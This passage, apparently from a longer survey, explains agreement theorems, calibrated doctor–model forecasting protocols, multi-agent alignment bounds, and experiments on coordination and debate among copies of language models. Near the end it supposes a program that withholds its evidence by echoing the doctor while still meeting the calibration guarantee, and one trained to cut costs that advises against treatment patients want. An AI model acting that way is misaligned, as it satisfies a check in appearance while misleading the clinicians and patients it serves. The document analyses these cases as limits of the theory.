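The ordinary procedure is slow in some cases. In one of Aaronson's examples, Ana and Ben each have a private list of coin tosses. Ana's first toss moves the quantity they are estimating up or down by $2\varepsilon$. Whether Ben's first toss matches it moves the quantity by another $2\varepsilon$, as does whether Ana's second toss matches Ben's first, and so on. When Ana states her estimate, Ben learns her first toss, compares it with his own and moves $2\varepsilon$ away from her. His reply then moves her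 estimate $2\varepsilon$ away from his. Each message resolves one disagreement but creates another, and this continues for almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages. They can do much better if each sends a single list of tosses in which every entry is more likely to be random than the one before it. This spreads the disagreement so thinly over the list that their estimates probably end up within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

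The bound counts messages only until the estimates first come close, and they may move apart again. It also depends on the prior being a good guide. If Ana and Ben both considered the patient's actual condition almost impossible, they may need far more messages than they expected.

### The cost of working out each message

Two computers can easily exchange two thousand messages, but computing each message requires averaging over possible states. If the relevant facts fill 10,000 bits, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible states, too many for anyone to average over.

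Aaronson therefore gives Ana and Ben two more modest abilities. They can work out the quantity for any fully described state, and they can draw random states that fit what either of them knew at the start. Ana can then estimate the chance of infection by sampling possible patients. But to learn from Ben's number, she has to work out what he would have said about each of those patients. This depends on which patients he would have considered possible, what she would have said about those, and so on. This produces a branching tree of imagined cases, with one level for each message in the conversation.

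Sampling also introduces small errors, which matter if Ana's estimate is close to the boundary between two messages. Aaronson hides these errors by having both speakers add a little random noise to every number they state. The method succeeds only if a referee who has unlimited computing power and knows all the facts is almost unable to tell from the transcript whether the speakers were perfect Bayesians.

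The number of samples doesn't depend on how much Ana and Ben know, but it is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. Even if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 1/2, which hardly counts as agreement, the number is more than $2^{36{,}864}$, which has over 11,000 digits. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives a number with more than 200 billion digits. Aaronson accepts that this is impractical, but he expects others to improve on it. He also suggests that real agents may have a shortcut, because they may be able to imagine only cases that fit the conversation so far, while his agents imagine cases at random and discard most of them.

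### Back to the priors

Before this work, Aaronson would have blamed lasting disagreements either on limited time and computing power or on someone being dishonest, irrational or indifferent to the truth. Afterwards he blamed them on people not starting from a common prior. He thinks that Sunday school teachers, for example, help to set five-year-olds' priors, and that the children are obviously not updating a shared prior over the world's religions.

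Aaronson also doubts that anything could determine what the common prior is. Shared human genes can't, because a prior that covers every possible experience must give some probability to finding out that one is an alien with five legs, and it is hard to see why the alien should start from a different prior. Another proposal gives more probability to experiences that a shorter computer program could produce, but the prior then depends on the choice of programming language. Aaronson responds to Hanson's argument from pre-priors that Alice can calculate what she would believe with Bob's prior without adopting that belief.

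The bound on messages supports Aaronson's conclusion, because it shows that people who share a prior don't need long conversations to come close to agreement. The bound on calculation supports it much less, because although the work need not grow with the amount people know, the bound still allows more work than any person or machine could do. Aaronson proved only that this many samples are enough, not that agents need them all, so limited computing power may still explain some disagreements. Lederman's examples suggest another explanation, that people share a prior without this being common knowledge.

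### A condition that a record can test

According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Aaronson's result leaves open when agents can reach agreement with a feasible amount of computing, and when the estimate they agree on is roughly correct. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, make progress on both questions by dropping the assumptions of a common prior and perfect reasoning. They consider a doctor and a predictive model trained on data from far more patients than the doctor has seen. The doctor has evidence the model lacks, such as how the patient reacts to touch.

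Collina and colleagues rely on *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients she gives a 30% chance of infection turn out to be infected. They require a slightly stronger condition, *conversation calibration*. If we group the cases by what the other party has just said, a party's forecasts in each round must still match the outcomes on average within each group.

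Suppose the model opens with 30%. The doctor examines the patient and answers 60%. To check the doctor, we collect all the past cases in which the model said 30% and she answered 60%. She meets the condition if about 60% of those patients were infected. Say there were 100 of them, and 60 were infected. If we measure error by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for infected, 0 for not), the model's 30% has an average error of

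$$0.6(0.7^2) + 0.4(0.3^2) = 0.33$$

and the doctor's 60% has an average error of 0.24. Her answer has reduced the error by 0.09, which is the square of the gap between the two forecasts.

The model then gives a new estimate, perhaps 55%, based on its record of how often patients were infected when the doctor said 60% at this point. If the chosen tolerance is $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two estimates are close enough for the exchange to stop. A laboratory test later shows whether the patient was infected, and the result goes into the record for future cases.

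Every time the forecasts differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the newer one reduces the average squared error by more than $\varepsilon^2$ for those patients. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so if both parties are perfectly calibrated in this sense, all but a share $\delta$ of their conversations end within $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. This is Aaronson's bound, with a share of cases in place of a probability under the prior. Their final forecasts are also at least as accurate on average as either party's first forecasts.

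Nobody is perfectly calibrated after a few cases. Collina and colleagues allow for this by doubling the limit, to 4,000 rounds in our example, and requiring on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^6\delta^3)$ cases. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about eight billion cases, up to a constant factor. If both are 1/4, it is about 260,000. The number of samples Aaronson needed was exponential in the same expression, so this is a large improvement, but guaranteeing close agreement still takes more patients than any hospital will see.

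A developer can convert any existing model to meet the condition. The converted model keeps its original first forecast, and an efficient algorithm chooses its later replies. It is then approximately calibrated whoever it talks to. No such conversion exists for the doctor, so the guarantee also depends on her being calibrated. A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior would be calibrated, and someone with good judgement who keeps track of her results might be too.

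In another version, the doctor and the model recommend treatments without stating any numbers, and they stop when each estimates that the other's recommendation is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With treatments valued from 0 to 1, our example needs at most 201 rounds on 95% of days, once there are enough cases. The model needs the value the doctor places on each outcome, which Collina and colleagues assume it has.

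### Quick agreement on a bad decision

Calibration doesn't prevent empty agreement like the one Ana and Ben reached about their two private coins. Their answer of 1/2 was perfectly calibrated, because the coins match half the time.

The loss can be much greater when there are more possibilities. Suppose Ana and Ben each know a secret number from 0 to 31. The code of a safe is the sum of the two numbers, minus 32 if the sum is 32 or more. Charlie knows neither number and has one attempt to open the safe. Ana and Ben each consider all 32 codes equally likely. If both recommend code 0 by default, they agree immediately, and Charlie succeeds one time in 32. If each had instead sent Charlie their number, which takes five bits, he would have opened the safe every time.

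Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, prove that agreement can be this bad in general. If $c$ is the smallest number of bits that allows a perfect decision, there are problems in which agents agree at once on an action that is worth only

$$2^{-c/2}$$

on a scale where the best possible result is 1. The safe fits this formula, with $c = 10$.

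Agreement that further talk would never change is at least that good, but reaching it can take a very long time. Bedaywi and colleagues describe problems in which a few bits would be enough for a good decision, but the number of rounds before agreement becomes permanent grows in proportion to the number of things each agent might have observed. With a million possible observations, Ana could send hers in full with 20 bits, while an exchange of recommendations might take on the order of a million rounds to reach permanent agreement. Aaronson's bound doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the first time the agents nearly agree.

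Bedaywi and colleagues instead use an algorithm that sorts everything each agent might observe into a limited number of categories. It chooses the categories so that replacing each action's value with its average within them would barely change the results of any short conversation. The agents then tell each other only which categories their observations fall into. A doctor, for instance, might have thousands of combinations of symptoms to report, but only a few distinctions among them may affect the choice of treatment.

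If some short conversation would lead to a good decision, the algorithm finds one that is nearly as good in a reasonable time. The length of the conversation it finds doesn't depend on how many observations are possible. But that conversation can be exponentially longer than the shortest one that would work, and some increase of this kind is unavoidable. If ten bits are enough for a perfect decision, no fast algorithm can always find a perfect conversation of fewer than 256 bits, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

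This is a better guarantee than agreement offers. It also applies more widely than earlier results about when agreement uses all the evidence, because Bedaywi and colleagues show that the rectangle substitutes condition already implies that a short, useful conversation exists. But their algorithm requires the probability of every pair of observations and the value of each action for that pair. The doctor and the model in Collina and colleagues' protocol can start without this information and learn from their results.

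### Many tasks and many agents

An AI system that works with many people would have to agree with them about much more than one patient. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, uses agreement as a model of *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. In the model, $N$ agents, both people and machines, work on $M$ tasks. Each task has a finite number of states and a quantity between 0 and 1 for the agents to estimate. Each agent has its own prior for each task. The agents succeed if, with high probability, their final estimates for every task are within that task's $\varepsilon$ of each other.

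If no task has more than $D$ states, Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most of order

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

For one task and two agents, this is $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is 40,000. The first term can be far larger, since a task described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states. The $D$ term arises because the agents start without a common prior, and Aaronson's bound, which assumes one, does not include it.

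| How the parties reach agreement | What they need at the start | Limit | With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating estimates | A common prior | $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages | 2,000 |
| Stating calibrated forecasts | A long record of outcomes | $2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ rounds | 4,000 |
| Recommending actions | A long record and known aims | $1/(\delta\varepsilon) + 1$ rounds | 201 |
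| Nayebi's protocol for one task and two agents | Knowledge of each other's partitions | Order $D + 1/(\delta^2\varepsilon^2)$ messages | $D$ + 40,000, up to a constant |

Doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term of Nayebi's bound by 128, and doubling the number of tasks multiplies it by 8. When the agents have a common prior and can all talk to one another, doubling their number multiplies Aaronson's bound for the same guarantee by only 8.

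These are upper limits, so a better protocol might need fewer messages. But Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which implies that every protocol needs a very large number of messages when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. This makes sense for unrelated tasks, because agreeing about one doesn't help with the next. Agents with limited computing power who send noisy messages face further slowdowns that are exponential in the number of states, tasks and agents.

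Nayebi treats the framework as a best case, since its agents are rational and want to agree, and concludes that whatever is inefficient there should be avoided in practice. That is reasonable advice against settling a huge number of separate objectives one at a time. It is weaker as a forecast about real systems, because real tasks usually resemble each other. A doctor and a program that have agreed about one patient with pneumonia have already settled some of what they need to agree on for the next. Nayebi also allows that agreement may be more feasible when agents can avoid the explosion in the number of states or have a scalable way to coordinate.

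### From agreed estimates to shared aims

Agents can satisfy Nayebi's definition and still want different things, as Fearon's two countries did. A patient and a hospital's program may agree about an operation's cost and chance of success, but if the developers trained the program to reduce spending, it may advise against the operation even though the patient wants it.

One could answer that they can estimate how good an outcome is by the patient's own standards. Nayebi does this when he fits cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier model of alignment, into the framework. In that model, a robot doesn't know at first what a person wants, but it receives the same reward as the person. If they agree about the reward, the robot knows what the person wants. It acts on this knowledge only because the model has already given it the person's aims. Knowledge alone wouldn't ensure that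 it helps the person, since a swindler may also know exactly what his victim wants.

Estimates of what people want are also harder to check. A laboratory test can show whether the doctor's 60% was well calibrated, but no test shows how much a patient values another year of life. The program could compare its estimates with what patients later say, but its own advice may have influenced their answers.

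Like the original exchange of opinions, all of these protocols require the parties to report sincerely. A record of outcomes would reveal a program that regularly exaggerated the risk of infection, but not necessarily one that withheld evidence. Suppose the program always opens with the overall infection rate and then repeats whatever the doctor says. If the doctor is calibrated, so is the program, and they agree by the third round. This satisfies the theorem, because the final forecast is no worse than the doctor's own, but she has learned nothing from the program's evidence. The guarantee also excludes a share $\delta$ of cases, which could include the most important ones.

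The bounds are mathematical results that hold for any people and machines that meet their conditions, but real people and machines may not meet them. In McKelvey and Page's experiment, people who knew the odds still pooled only part of their information, so few doctors are likely to reason like Aaronson's agents. Calibration is a lower standard, and a hospital could check whether its doctors meet it by recording each exchange of forecasts along with the patient's test result.

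Collina and colleagues think their theory could help explain why language models reach a consensus and become more accurate when they debate by reading each other's answers and revising their own. But the models debate in ordinary language, and the theorem covers only numbers and recommended actions. To apply it, researchers would have to obtain a number or a recommended action from every turn of a debate, then check a long series of them against the correct answers.

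## Copies of one AI model playing together (from 2020)

Two copies of a language model share far more than a doctor and a program do. A language model is a neural network that reads a text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Training sets the numbers inside the network, called its *weights*, and every copy has the same weights. The copies therefore share whatever prior, aims and decision method the model has. If they also get the same prompt, they have the same evidence, which makes them the closest real example of agents with identical information.

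Copies can still act differently. The software that runs a model usually draws each word at random from the probabilities the model computes, so two copies may answer the same question differently. They may also have different *contexts*, meaning the text each has read and written so far. Their prompts may also give them different roles, such as Player 1 and Player 2.

The theory of symmetry breaking implies that, without any of these differences, two copies could never leave a room by different doors. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a remedy that needs only randomness and one message from each copy. Each copy draws a string of random bits and announces it, and the copy with the lower string takes the first door. With ten bits, the two copies have a 1 in 1,024 chance of drawing the same string.

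### The odd lever

Before language models became common, researchers often trained programs by *self-play*, in which a program learns a game by playing with itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied what happens when such a program plays with a partner it did not train with. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a few hints. Self-play programs averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 with programs from separate runs of the same kind of training. Each run had produced its own code for hints. For example, one program gave a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

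Their lever game is a simple example of the problem. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine of the levers pay 1.0 if both players choose the same one, and the tenth pays 0.9 if both choose it. The players have no shared names for the levers and can't agree on one beforehand. If each picks one of the nine better levers at random, they match with probability 1/9, so their expected payoff is about 0.11. But only one lever pays 0.9, so both can identify it and get 0.9 for certain by choosing it.

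Self-play never leads to this choice. A program that practises with itself can settle on any of the nine better levers and earn 1.0, so it has no reason to accept 0.9. Hu and colleagues' alternative, *other-play*, shuffles the names of interchangeable things separately for each player during training. A strategy then earns

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two players' parts in the strategy, $\phi$ is a random renaming, $J$ is the payoff, and $\mathbb{E}_{\phi}$ is the average over all renamings. If the strategy is for both to pull a particular 1.0 lever, the renaming sends the second player to each of the nine levers equally often, so the strategy earns 1/9. No renaming moves the 0.9 lever, because no other lever is like it.

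In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable. Shuffling them raised the average score between separately trained programs from 2.52 to 15.32. Having the programs practise predicting which cards were playable raised it to 17.65 on its own and to 22.07 when combined with shuffling. Hu and colleagues then tested both kinds of program with 20 people from a board game club, who averaged 15.75 with the other-play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. Hu and colleagues argue that designers who can't consult each other can do no better than all using other-play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls their proof informal and states the problem more rigorously.

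Two copies of one finished program have an easier task than strangers. If both see the levers in the same order and always pull the first good one, they get 1.0. But a language model answers partly at random. Suppose it pulls its favourite lever with probability $p$ and otherwise pulls one of the other eight good levers at random. Two copies then match with probability

$$p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{8}$$

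This is higher than 0.9 only if $p$ is above about 0.95. Copies with a weaker habit should pull the odd lever, as strangers should.

### Thirteen models and their copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 53,000 one-shot games between copies of the same model. They told each copy that the others were running the same model, but the copies couldn't communicate and had no memory of earlier games. Two of the 13 models were commercial and run on a provider's computers: Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The other 11 were smaller models that anyone can download, with about 1 to 14 billion weights.

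In the two-player games, each copy saw a payoff table with 2 to 10 options per player and an instruction to maximise its own reward. It answered with a probability for each option. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the labels of the options, to prevent a model that favours the first option from appearing to coordinate. They then scored the players' total payoff $a$ by the rule

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N \\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N \end{cases}$$

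Here $O$ is the best total in the table, $W$ is the worst, and $N$ is the total in the worst equilibrium that treats the two players alike. A score of 1 means the best possible total, 0 means the same total as that equilibrium, and −1 means the worst possible total.

For example, in *battle of the sexes*, both players want to match, but one prefers A and the other prefers B. Suppose each player gets 3 for matching on their favourite, 2 for matching on the other option, and nothing if they don't match. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each chooses their favourite with probability 3/5 and gets 1.2 on average, so $N$ is 2.4. If both choose A, the total is 5 and the score is 1. If each chooses their favourite, the total is 0 and the score is −1.

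This standard can be easy to beat. In the earlier version of Hi-Lo, the equilibrium in which both players randomise gives a total of 4/3. Two copies that both chose the worse option would get a total of 2 and score 0.25, so they would count as beating the Nash equilibrium.

Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but only between 0.47 and 0.60 in battle of the sexes, the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which each player can give up some reward to benefit both. In these three games, a player's own interest can conflict with maximising the total reward, and each copy's instructions were to maximise its own. A copy that defects in the prisoner's dilemma may be following those instructions. It would have a selfish reason to cooperate if it concluded that its partner would make the same choice. Douglas Hofstadter called this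 idea *superrationality* in 1983.

The smaller models usually scored above the equilibrium when copies had to match, but several failed when copies had to choose differently. In the game that rewards different choices, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, so their copies must usually have chosen the same option. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in battle of the sexes, about what copies would get if each nearly always chose its own favourite. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

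Sinishaw and colleagues say these failures happen because copies with the same information have nothing to break the tie. But GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that rewards different choices. In the simplest version of that game, copies that couldn't tell themselves apart would score at most 0 on average, however well they reasoned. So Luna's copies must have used some difference between them, most likely that one was Player 1 and the other was Player 2.

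Roles also seemed to matter in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), where different models played each other at battle of the sexes. In 11 of 12 pairings, they settled mostly or entirely on the first player's preferred option, whichever model had that role. But that option was also listed first, so a habit of choosing the first option would explain the result equally well.

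Sinishaw and colleagues also tested two teams of two or three copies each, in games where the payoffs depended only on how many members of each team chose each option. With two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did best, both scoring 0.13 when the teams had to divide themselves between the options in similar proportions. Most of the other models scored below 0. In a game that paid only if enough members of each team chose the right option, all the models beat the equilibrium, scoring up to 0.59.

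With three options, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of game, and the best score was 0.24. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the copies had too many possibilities to consider. Three team members can split between two options in 4 ways and among three options in 10 ways. But most of the low scores were between −0.26 and 0, so the copies were usually only somewhat worse than the equilibrium. To save money, Sinishaw and colleagues left Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games, so the experiment didn't test whether the two strongest models would have done better.

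### Knowing that the partner is a copy

Sinishaw and colleagues always told the models that they were playing with copies, so the scores can't show whether the models used this information. A model that cooperated with everyone would score just as well. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without this information in a game called Cat & Dog.

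Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, can guess which it is. They gain 10 if he is right, lose 10 if he is wrong, and gain 0.5 if he declines to guess. Before he guesses, Alice can switch on a light on his side, leave it off, remove the wall for a loss of 5, or end the game for a gain of 1.

If Alice and Bob both take "on" to mean cat, or both take it to mean dog, they gain 10 every time. But if Bob is equally likely to use either code, a guess based on the light gains them nothing on average. Alice should then remove the wall, which is like pulling the odd lever and gives them 10 − 5 = 5 for certain.

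Copies could do better when they had a firm convention. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so its copies coordinated, but it failed in a game with GPT-5.2, which interpreted the light the opposite way. In 100 games between copies, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and broke even or lost in 53% of its games.

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical instance. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall in only about 5% of its turns, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned the light on for both cats and dogs, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two smaller models, which had almost always removed the wall, now did so only about half the time when they saw a dog. Hayler and colleagues conclude that the models behaved as though they had a consistent idea of the natural code when they didn't. Knowing that its partner is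 a copy helps a model only if it also knows how consistent it is.

Stronger models don't reliably do better at this game. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

A short written rule did help. Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any signalling code that they could replace with an equally good one, and GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then scored exactly 5 in every game. But the rule was harmful in a similar ten-round game, where the players could establish a code as they went along. Grok's average score fell from 95.80 to 50.00 because its copies took the safe option in every round.

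### What stands out to a model

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared the focal points that models and people use. They took 28 questions from an experiment published in 2010, in which about 50 people in each of Amsterdam and Nottingham chose from short lists. The instructions were to pick any option, guess what a partner had picked, or try to match a partner's answer. Each model answered every question 90 times under each instruction, with the options in three different orders.

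To measure agreement, Aharon and colleagues took the probability that two randomly chosen answers match and multiplied it by the number of options. This index is about 1 if everyone answers at random, and with five options it is 5 if everyone gives the same answer.

| City and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
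| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Each column of models combines two or three versions from one developer, so they are closely related but not exact copies. The prompts also described the partner only as "another LLM".

People's answers were close to random when they simply picked, but they agreed much more when they tried to coordinate. The models already agreed when they simply picked, and trying to coordinate added little. The models' agreement therefore seems to come mainly from shared habits and only slightly from predicting a partner. When Aharon and colleagues combined seven models from three developers, whose habits differ more, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions that required guessing or coordinating.

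One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored when simply picking. When the prompt recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models favoured "win nothing" and scored 3.25. Another question listed four American states and Ontario. People trying to coordinate mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first.

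Longer reasoning didn't improve the results. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway, which works only if both partners see the list in the same order. When the five options were years, models often chose 1979 because it was the only prime, whereas people trying to guess a partner's choice mostly said 2000.

Models and people have trouble coordinating with each other when their focal points differ. In a mixed sample of answers from people and GPT-oss-120B, the coordination index was 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. When models were asked to choose as someone from the relevant city would, they agreed with each other at least as much as people did, but the index for the mixed samples was still 0.09 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.49 lower in Nottingham.

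Aharon and colleagues also used a game in which the players' interests conflict. Two players each decide who should get every disc on a board. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Over ten boards, the combined payoff was about 51 for pairs of people and about 61 when a language model played one side against people's recorded choices. If two copies shared a greedy rule and each claimed every disc, they would lose about 42 between them.

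### Debate among copies

The copies in these experiments couldn't talk to each other. In *multi-agent debate*, by contrast, several copies answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, and the group usually settles on the most common final answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much of the benefit of debate comes from the discussion. They gave seven sets of questions to five copies of a model and compared debate with a simple vote on the copies' first answers.

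| Model and questions | One copy | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of all sets | 72% | 77% | 74% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of all sets | 62% | 72% | 69% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 81% | 99% | 76% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 79% | 79% | 81% | 81% |

In these debates, every copy read all the others' answers. On average, the simple vote also beat the other forms of debate that Choi and colleagues tried with these two models, although debate did slightly better on some sets of questions.

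They explain this with a mathematical model that works like an urn of balls. Suppose a copy's urn holds 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. Five copies start with the same urn and each gives an answer. Each copy then adds one ball to its urn for every answer, including its own. On average 3 of the 5 answers are right, so the expected share of balls for the right answer becomes

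$$\frac{6+3}{10+5} = 0.6$$

The share may go up or down in any one debate, but its average stays the same after every round. Mathematicians call this a *martingale*. The proof assumes that each copy reads answers from copies that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly flat from round to round.

This makes sense because the other answers contain no new evidence about the question. When Ana and Ben exchanged probabilities, Ana learned something about what Ben had seen from his probability. A copy with the same prompt has seen nothing that the listener hasn't, and the listener might just as easily have given the same answer.

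Voting helps because copies make some of their mistakes at random, and a majority can correct independent errors, as with Ana's advisers. But if a model favours a wrong answer, the majority will usually choose it too. Adding more copies makes this more likely, because they all share that tendency.

Debate can weaken a later vote because copies that have read the same answers may start to make the same mistakes. This could explain why the vote loses its advantage, but not why the group was less accurate than a single copy after five rounds of debate on arithmetic. The urn model doesn't predict so large a loss.

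The urn model also counts answers but leaves out the reasons behind them. Copies with the same evidence may still notice different things in it. One may find a step in a proof that the others missed, and the others may recognise it as correct when they read it. Debate should help if copies are better at recognising a good argument than at finding one.

To estimate the possible gain, Choi and colleagues stopped copies from giving up a right answer once they had found it. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. A practical rule, under which copies sometimes adopted the majority's answer, reached about 76%, slightly below a simple vote. They also gave the copies different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist. On the medical questions, two rounds of debate between these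 personas scored 84%, compared with 82% for a vote. On mathematics problems, the best form of debate scored 89%, compared with 94% for a vote.

Debate is more useful to copies that have read different documents, because a copy can learn something from its partner's answer. But Choi and colleagues show that if the copies only count answers, a measure of the group's belief in the right answer stays the same on average, even when the copies differ. To benefit from their different evidence, the copies have to work out what evidence led to each answer or show each other the documents.
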